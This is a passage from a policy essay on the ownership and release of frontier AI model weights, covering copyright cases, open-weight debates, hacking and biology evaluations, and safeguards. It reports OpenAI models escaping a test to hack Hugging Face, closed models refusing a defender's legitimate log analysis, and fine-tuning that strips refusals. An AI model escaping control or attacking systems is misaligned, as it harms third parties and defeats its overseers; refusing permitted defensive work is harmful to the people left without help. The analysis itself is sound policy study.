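People now use models to research and draft their arguments, so a government that owned the only good model could quietly make some arguments harder to produce. This is a serious objection to a single public owner. But in Friedman's example, paper suppliers protect dissent because there are many of them and they don't care what customers print. Frontier developers are few, they decide what their models will discuss, and they choose their customers. The objection therefore supports having many holders more than it supports private ownership,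 and open weights would answer it better than a few closed services.

Friedman's worry about depending on the state also applies to depending on a company. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. A customer of a closed model is in a similar but far milder position. A business built on the service can do little if the developer changes the terms or the model, and on Pettit's view it has a complaint even if the developer never changes either.

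Williams describes how such dependence could develop in science. Since Robert Maxwell turned academic journals into a large business, commercial publishers have tried to control the literature and then make themselves indispensable at every stage of research. They have not fully succeeded because researchers write the papers and can take them elsewhere, a limit that would not apply to a company whose models wrote the papers.

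How much this matters depends on whether users can switch models. A business that loses access to a closed model can now move to an open one that is only slightly less capable, though it would then depend on whoever owns the chips that run it. It also has no right to the next open model, and Moonshot could stop publishing its weights at any time.

Users who depend on a model have a reasonable claim to secure access on fair terms, and perhaps to advance notice of changes to it. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, that means a firmer right of access and a limit on the developer's right of exclusion. The claim does not obviously include a right to copy the weights, since most users could not run them.

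### What a common input entitles people to

Other arguments for sharing control look at where models came from:

1. Nobody could build a frontier model without the accumulated writing of millions of people.
2. That writing accounts for most of the model's value.
3. People who supply most of the value of a thing are entitled to a share of it.
4. So the public is entitled to a share of the model.

Senator Bernie Sanders bases his public-ownership bill on this reasoning. The first premise is hard to dispute. OpenAI has conceded in a legal filing that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

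The second premise is less secure. Williams concludes from Kandpal and Raffel's estimate that the work done inside AI companies is "incidental" by comparison. But the cost of replacing an input is different from its contribution. A model can't be built without the text or without the chips and engineers, so no calculation can divide its value between them. Public text also can't explain why one model is better than another, because the companies all start from much the same collections and are spending more and more on their own data.

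The third premise is the weakest. A historian who spends ten years in a public library does not owe the writers on its shelves a share of her book. A villager who grazes sheep on common land owns the wool. Locke says the same of turf and ore that a person takes from land he has a right to use "in common with others". The villager's duty to the rest of the village is to follow the rules of the pasture and help keep it in good condition. Normally, people who share a resource have a claim to its upkeep and to their own continued use of it, but the products belong to whoever made them.

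The case is different when the input belonged to someone, as a copyrighted novel does. Under Justinian's *Institutes* (533), when one person made something from another's materials, ownership depended on whether it could be turned back into those materials. A gold cup belonged to the owner of the gold because it could be melted down, while wine belonged to the winemaker, and the owner of the grapes had to seek compensation.

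Model weights are mostly like wine made from someone else's grapes. Training mixes the effects of millions of texts in the same numbers, and nobody can separate them afterwards, so an author's natural claim is for payment. Sometimes, though, a user can get a text back out of a model almost word for word, which is closer to melting a cup back into its metal. The comparison is imperfect, since winemaking uses up the grapes and training leaves the texts intact, but it suggests that authors whose works can be recovered have a stronger claim than everyone else.

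Some contributors also set terms. The GNU General Public License, which covers much free software, lets anyone use and change a program on condition that they release derivative works under the same licence. Wikipedia applies a similar condition to its text. People who wrote for these projects gave their work on the understanding that others would share in return, and a closed model trained on it arguably breaks that understanding. They have the best moral case for a say over the weights, though they can ask for openness rather than a dividend. The law gives them little help, since American courts have generally rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. Their text is also a small part of the training data, and a developer cannot open only the corresponding part of the weights.

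### The enclosure argument

Williams, an astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, made a broader complaint in October 2026, comparing AI with the enclosure of English common land. A lord formally owned that land, but villagers had the right to graze animals, grow food and gather firewood on it. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners fenced off most of it as private property, and the villagers lost their rights. Williams acknowledges that the villagers were desperately poor before enclosure and that some communities agreed to it, but follows the historian E. P. Thompson in calling it robbery.

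On this account, the scientific literature is also a commons. Researchers build it by writing papers and checking each other's work, mostly without direction from markets or managers. AI companies can now turn it into private wealth on a scale no publisher could, and they do so without asking anyone. Their products also overwhelm the people who maintain such commons. Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with language models, and researchers whom Williams cites found more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

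The obvious reply to the comparison with enclosure is that a fence keeps the villager out of the field, while a paper that a company has copied remains available to every reader. Williams concedes that in a limited sense the existing commons are "left untouched". Locke's treatment of enclosure supports the reply. He held that nobody may enclose an English common without the consent of the other commoners, partly because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been. That reason does not apply to copying, which leaves the whole in place.

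This answers the complaint about existing text, but a body of knowledge also needs people who keep adding to it. Editors lose time rejecting machine-written papers. Contributors who see companies selling their work may stop contributing or move it behind a login, and readers would then lose access. Williams presents the collapse of these communities as plausible but does not claim that it has already happened. AI also gives something back, including new mathematical results, and Williams considers whether AI companies might be more like sellers of fertiliser.

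Common ownership of the weights would not solve the problem of machine-written papers and might make it worse, because anyone with an open model can produce them. Better remedies would be money for editors and reviewers, limits on submissions, and guaranteed public access to the literature. Some proposals would put the data itself in a public trust.

### When weights contain a copy

Authors have a much stronger legal claim if the file contains their work, so courts have had to consider what that means. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

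*P*(*x*₁ … *xₙ*) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*xₙ* | *x*₁ … *xₙ*₋₁)

Suppose a passage has fifty tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one half, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in a quadrillion tries. At 99 percent per token, it will do so about 60 percent of the time. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that computer scientists call the second case memorisation, meaning that the model gives unusually high probability to a particular sequence from its training data. The main cause is probably repetition of the same item in that data.

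Even the developers don't know where a model stores particular information, so researchers can't find a memorised novel by opening the file. They have to prompt the model and see what comes out. Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and had it choose the most probable token at every step. It produced what was effectively the full text of the first Harry Potter novel. In the samples they show, most of the differences from the book were formatting and American spelling.

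Models cannot store all their training data this way. The former head of Stability AI said that Stable Diffusion, its image generator, compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, less than it normally takes to record the colour of a single pixel. But the model could still store a few heavily repeated images quite well. Size is even weaker evidence against storage in the largest language models, since Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would hold about three million novels as plain text. Whether a model contains a work therefore has to be determined case by case.

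Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that the weights contain a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Anthropic and Meta, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

If a model's published weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads them makes another copy, even if they never ask the model for the text. American courts might still excuse this as fair use. If they don't, the novelist could sue those people for copyright infringement, though the model's developer probably couldn't.

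### How the authors have fared in court

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. It dropped its complaint about training because the training had not taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" because making them in Britain would have infringed copyright, and that people imported this copy by downloading it. Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its pictures.

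In November 2025 the High Court accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but held that Stability AI's model weights were not one. The judge reasoned that the weights had never contained or stored a copy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. She gave Getty permission to appeal, writing in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that this was a point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The High Court decided that making a file by copying works does not turn the file into a copy, but it did not have to decide what follows when a model has memorised a work.

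The Munich Regional Court has twice ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. In November 2025 it found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's case is under appeal.

The second case concerned Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, and six compositions including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's testers gave the model each song's lyrics, title and style, but none of its melody. They generated between 4 and 176 recordings per song and submitted one of each, according to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies*. The recordings reproduced recognisable melodies and harmonies, and the court inferred that these were in the weights. The inference is sound, because 176 attempts would not produce the tune of "Daddy Cool" by chance.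 But a song that takes dozens of attempts may not be straightforward to extract, so an American court applying the test that Lemley and Cooper predict might decide differently.

On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works at issue as parameters in its model, offering that model in Germany, and copying the works for training in the United States (PPC Land, *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*). The court also refused to apply Europe's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying to analyse patterns. It said that not all models memorise their training data, so the ruling covers these works and two versions of Suno's model, not AI training in general.

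The judges applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and found no fair use, as SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) describes. Individual authors may not be able to do the same as GEMA, since only collecting societies can bring such claims over foreign acts in a German court, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Suno must also disclose information and pay damages, but the law firm CMS notes that the judgment is not yet final.

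Developers generally can't locate a song among a model's weights, so an order to remove six songs in practice means withdrawing the model from the country or training a new one. The order lets composers veto a particular use of their work but gives them no say in how Suno runs its model. GEMA doesn't ask for that say. In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, it describes its goal as licences and appropriate payment.

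Europe's highest court has not yet ruled on generative AI. McDermott (2026) reports in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* that one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave an opinion in November 2026 in the first such case to reach the court. He suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. His suggestion concerns what a model produces, not what its weights contain.

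No American court has decided whether weights can be a copy of the works used to train them, although the US Copyright Office has said that they are a copy of any work they contain. Most of the more than one hundred American lawsuits concern companies' copying of works to train their models. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that this was fair use, though one stressed that the authors suing had offered too little evidence of lost sales. A Delaware judge ruled against Ross, a start-up that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that an appeals court has since ruled against Ross too, but specified that the case did not involve generative AI.

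The largest payment to authors so far came from a case about piracy. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books. Judge Alsup held that it could train on books it had bought but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and granted the lawyers part of the fees they wanted.

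Authors and publishers mostly welcomed the settlement money. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that they claimed for 91.3 percent of the works and that the judge overruled all 53 objections. Several objectors have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Williams calls the sum a pittance beside the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for, and it is 0.15 percent of one trillion. But the payment compensates authors for pirated copies, not for the value their books added to Claude, and it gives them no rights over Claude's weights.

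### Duties that come with power

Stewardship arguments don't depend on who made the model. Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people acquire special duties because others are vulnerable to their choices, whether or not they promised anything. The holder of a frontier model can expose strangers to fraud, cyberattacks or worse by guarding the weights badly or removing the model's safeguards. Those strangers can't protect themselves, so on Goodin's view the holder owes them care, even if it earned the model fairly and owns it completely.

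The law has long held some owners responsible for the harm their property causes when it escapes. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The English courts held that someone who collects a thing likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the damage, even if he was not careless. Nobody disputed that the mill owner owned the reservoir, and he was liable because he had chosen to keep it there. Stolen weights are worse than escaped water in one respect, because they can stay in circulation indefinitely, while water eventually drains away.

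The same duties would bind a public agency, a cooperative or a board of trustees, so stewardship doesn't help much in choosing among them. A developer may also use it as an excuse, claiming to keep its weights closed out of responsibility to the public when it mainly wants to avoid competition. Outsiders who can't inspect the model can't easily tell which motive is real, so a duty of care does little good unless someone other than the holder can enforce it.

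The duties fall most heavily on whoever holds the rights to manage the model and exclude others, because those rights give the holder the power to prevent harm. A developer that publishes its weights gives that power to everyone who downloads them, so it has to meet most of its own duty before releasing them.

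## Deciding whether weights can be released: benefits and misuse risk

In July 2026, governments and companies argued openly about how much a developer must do before it publishes weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US register of foreign firms that face export restrictions. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) interpreted these statements as a coordinated signal and noted reports that Beijing was considering limiting exports of its own companies' models.

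On 24 July more than 250 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argued against a prohibition. They asked for more computing power for start-ups, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

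Anthropic did not sign. In its reply of 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but would not stop criminals, who are rarely legitimate American businesses, or an authoritarian government that trains a model in secret for its army. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

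Both sides therefore rejected a blanket ban on open weights, but they differed over what should happen to a model found to be dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), called Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If testers can block a release, mandatory testing could soon rule out open weights at the frontier without an explicit ban. Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software on which open models run, so commercial interests don't settle the question either way.

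### Competition, control and outside research

The signatories argued that open weights create competition among model developers and in clouds, chips and applications. Price comparisons support this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open models with earlier closed ones of similar hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' own list prices, and the closed models were several months older.

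Cheap competition could also reduce investment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, according to ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, which rejects the claim. His worry about recovering training costs has some force, but a lag of several months still gives leading developers time to charge for being ahead. The wider economic gain from open models is harder to measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of it and reasoned by analogy from open-source software, which one econometric study estimates will add about 2.2 percent to national incomes in the long run.

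The case for user control became much stronger in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Nobody can switch off K3 for a company that runs it on its own chips, which also worries people who want a way to shut down a dangerous model.

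Outside research is a weaker argument for full release than it seems. Some safety research requires the weights, and AISI says its Model Transparency team relies on open ones, but a developer can give weights to selected researchers without publishing them. The signatories also compared open models with open-source software, where many readers find and repair flaws. People who run web servers install repairs because the flaws mainly hurt them, but a model's weak safeguards mainly hurt other people, and anyone who wants to attack those people will keep the unrepaired copy. Amodei seems right to dispute the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

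### How far open models trail on hacking

AISI's July estimate is the best public evidence on what a release adds. It is based on two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, at four levels of difficulty ranging from technical novice to someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens for each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

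In the second test, models attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs with up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Together the tests gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

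AISI treats the network result as the weaker one because it comes from fewer tests, and the test networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its researchers also didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But a lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leaders can handle tasks 55 percent as long as they can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks 36 percent as long. Newer closed models have since improved faster than that, and AISI warned that open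 models might not match their jump on the same schedule.

Kimi K3 arrived too late for that study. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

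The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Attackers and defenders so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software built for security testers, in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses, try them and learn from each failure. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, "combined with cheap,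 capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Illegal resellers sell access to other companies' models, including closed ones. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, so its report can't be used to estimate how much damage ending open releases would have prevented. It also said that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability and that good security practice would stop nearly everything it had seen. Attacks that were already possible had become more numerous, faster and more persistent. This increase still does harm because many organisations do not follow good practice.

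The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. An attack that month was an unusually good example. OpenAI models that had escaped from a test hacked Hugging Face, the software company that hosts most open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the request because real attack commands look the same whoever submits them. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days and avoided sending sensitive data to anyone else.

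Defenders have also gained a great deal from closed models. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give leading security firms and researchers access to the companies' strongest hacking models to find flaws in widely used software. The NCSC's chief executive said the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, though he did not say how many of them AI had found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Patches protect only the people who install them. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to favour attackers, at least for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

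The balance of benefits and misuse risk probably differs by use. An open model helped Hugging Face because the company needed an answer the same day and no closed provider could confirm who was asking. For finding flaws before attackers do, early access to the strongest model seems to matter more than owning a copy of a weaker one.

### Biological risk

In biology, models' abilities are clearer than the danger they pose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology.

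Those disclosures concern closed models, and public tests of open ones have focused on hacking. The same AISI report estimated that open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months, so the best open models of late 2026 have probably passed the level that worried the four companies in mid-2025. This is an inference from general ability, and it could be wrong for a model whose developer removed biological material from its training data. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, with its guardrails removed, how to make a virus to start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone, but not that the answer was correct or that a beginner could have followed it.

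People on both sides cite the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which experts from 30 countries helped to write. Özcan and colleagues stress its expectation that future models will help people of average expertise do serious damage. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues for openness partly because the report found that AI's effect on real biological attacks was unclear. Both readings are fair, because a good answer to a laboratory question removes one obstacle, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

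Amodei wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to develop, produce and distribute even in the best case, as with the American Covid vaccine programme. This argument does not depend on how likely an attack is. In software, a defender can sometimes publish a fix within hours, so evidence that open models help defenders against hackers gives little reassurance about biology.

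### Safeguards that survive release

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor requests, filter answers or ban users, so it must rely mainly on safeguards trained into the model. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this does not remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so fine-tuning can often undo the refusals, sometimes within minutes. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose, and that standard tests may not detect the change.

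Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with conventional safeguards could withstand. They were no worse at unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool.

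Filtering requires the developer to find the harmful text among trillions of words, and a large model may learn from the little that is missed. Modular training is meant to tolerate such misses. The developer trains the model so that text on a dangerous subject changes only one reserved group of weights, then deletes that group before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed seven times as many steps of further training to relearn biology as a model treated with an existing method for making models forget. Amodei cited newer work on modular training, by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, as a promising way to make open models safer.

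Modular training could also let a developer publish a model without the dangerous part and keep the complete version for approved laboratories. But Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to models that large. Hacking ability is probably also harder to remove than knowledge of biology, since it draws on the ordinary programming skill that customers want. Developers have to choose these methods before training, and they have little commercial reason to do so. They would have more reason if the US government adopted Hedlin's proposal to commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to buying American open models that meet performance and safety criteria.

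### Marginal risk

Some people who use a released model to do harm would otherwise have used something else, so the release causes only part of that harm. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then show what the model adds. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in 2024 and advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

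How much capability a release adds depends on what it is compared with. K3 completed six more steps on "The Last Ones" and scored eight points higher on the browser benchmark than GLM-5.2, which was already public. Compared with a world without open models, K3's release added all of its capabilities. A company board deciding about one model can reasonably compare it with models that are already public, because the board can't withdraw other companies' models. A legislator writing a rule for all developers needs something closer to the comparison with a world without open models.

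The following formula, with invented numbers, makes the reasoning explicit:

net harm = (*h* − *b*) × *L*

Here *h* is the misuse harm that the release adds each month, *b* is the harm that defenders prevent each month because they have the model, and *L* is the number of months until a comparable open model would have appeared anyway. Suppose *h* is $300 million and *b* is $100 million. A lag of four months gives a net harm of 200 × 4 = $800 million, and a lag of seven months gives $1.4 billion. If *b* were larger than *h*, the net harm would be negative, and a longer lag would make the release more beneficial.

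AISI's figure of four to seven months is the right value of *L* only for a model that matches the best closed models. K3 was already behind them, so its *L* was the time until another company published an equally good open model, which could have been weeks. The formula also leaves out the gains from privacy, research and lower prices, which a fuller calculation would subtract.

It fails more seriously on rare catastrophes. If the example also includes a 1 in 10,000 chance each month that the release enables a pandemic costing $10 trillion, *h* rises by $1 billion a month and the net harm rises to between $4.8 billion and $8.4 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the range is $41 billion to $71 billion, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the range is $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion. No available data could show which of these probabilities is right, yet the choice among them affects the result far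 more than anything researchers have measured about hacking.

The formula also leaves out that a developer can release later but can't undo a release. A model might be equally likely to do $300 million of net good a month or $200 million of net harm a month, for six months. Releasing it at once has an expected benefit of 6 × (150 − 100) = $300 million. Waiting a month for a test that reveals which case is true, and releasing only if the model does net good, has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 5 × 300 = $750 million. Real tests are less reliable than this one, but even a fairly poor test can justify a short wait.

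The last problem is that each release makes the next easier to justify. If a developer expects a rival to publish an equal model in two months, it can put its own net harm at only $400 million, and the rival can reason the same way. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. With the same *h* and *b*, the formula now gives about a third less harm for a release by a leading developer, although open models became better at hacking in the meantime. Marginal risk is still a good answer to exaggerated claims about a single model, but applying it to one model at a time would justify a series of releases that nobody would have approved as a whole.

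### Waiting for a first serious incident

Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable but opposes putting political effort into a ban now. He thinks people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then react strongly, or too strongly, after the first one. He concludes that campaigning in advance is worth the effort only where the first warning would come too late.

He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking would give warning, because criminals would do some billions of dollars of damage, companies would face lawsuits, and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He thinks biological attacks would also give warning, because most bioterrorists are incompetent, and AI would double the effectiveness of an attack before it multiplied it a thousandfold.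 A letter campaign that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring a ban. If the warnings never came, society would have kept the benefits of open models, including independence from a few large companies.

His main objection to his own argument is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. The objection deserves more weight than he gives it. Going from a doubling to a thousandfold increase takes about nine more doublings. At one every four months, that is three years, which might well include an attempt, but at one a month it is only nine months, which might easily pass without one.

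A ban after the first incident would also leave every earlier model in circulation. Alexander's plan limits the damage only if those models are much less dangerous than the ones the ban prevents, and if users can't improve them much. He notes that people with open weights can use a model but can't build on it as a leading laboratory could. This is mostly true, though better attack software can make an old model more dangerous. After he wrote, AI-assisted hacking rose in the autumn, and the NCSC responded mainly with security advice. That is weak evidence against his prediction, because the damage was well short of the disaster he had in mind, but governments may tolerate more gradual harm than he expects.

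### No restriction, or tests before release

In 2026 the United States had almost no restriction on releasing model weights. The White House finalised a voluntary safety review for frontier models in August, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the review framework by September. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade association of smaller technology companies. He points out that it lets a company avoid review by publishing its model's weights, even though publication can't be reversed.

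The more careful version of the no-restriction position, set out in AI Frontiers, would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when there is strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Uncertain rules burden open developers more than closed ones, because open developers can't control how others use their models. But the same article accepts that governments could require outside testing before release and the sharing of results with AISI or its American counterpart. Amodei, MacCarthy, and Özcan and colleagues also want testing, so it is the measure with the widest support, although it was not among the July letter's requests.

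Critics object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by distillation or fine-tuning, but that doesn't really answer the objection. A better answer is to test what a model can do after testers have tried to remove its safeguards, since criminals will use that version. The K3 assessment suggests that a basic test can be quick. AISI and its American partner published results a week after Moonshot announced the model, though they ran only a small selection of hacking tests and had no power to delay the release.

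Testing is useful only if someone decides in advance what result would stop a release. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Under the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models, open developers should concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. Users may also find better ways to draw on a model's abilities after it passes, so the standard should leave a margin for such improvements.

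### Delay and vetted access

Delaying the release of weights lets defenders work with the strongest closed models before everyone has something similar. AISI describes this lag as preparation time. Moonshot waited only 11 days between offering K3 as a service and publishing its weights. A longer wait would not require anyone to prove that a model was dangerous, but it would stop helping once another company published an equally capable model. A developer that held back frontier weights for a year would probably get most of the benefit in the first four to seven months, unless its competitors also had to wait.

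OpenAI already practises a form of delay. It released its open gpt-oss models two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model, and approved their release partly because they were behind the frontier. One objection, made in AI Frontiers, is that a permanent gap would leave workers and small businesses renting the best tools from a few companies. This drawback is real and grows with the length of the gap. Six months seems tolerable for most users, but several years would be much harder to defend.

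Vetted access lets the developer choose who may use a model's dangerous abilities. Glasswing and Daybreak show that it can help defenders find flaws at scale. Hugging Face's experience shows the weakness of relying on it, because a company under attack can't wait for approval, and the companies that most need help may not be the ones developers choose. Developers could reduce this problem by approving hospitals, utilities and software hosts before an emergency. Giving vetted users a service is also safer than giving them the weights, since a single leaked copy could make the weights public.

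### Whether a ban could work

A ban could cover all capable open models, only Chinese ones, or only those that fail a test. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the US had not banned Chinese open models from the commercial market or put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower rules. One House bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, along with any model substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. These changes can make a model's origins hard to trace, so the rule would depend heavily on suppliers being honest about them.

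A ban on Chinese models would take cheap tools away from the businesses least likely to misuse them. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares the ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and warns of retaliation. Hedlin adds that other countries would keep using the Chinese models, and that the United States would lose its influence over the models' safety.

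The case for banning only models that fail a test is stronger. Sceptics answer that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse images without expecting perfect compliance.

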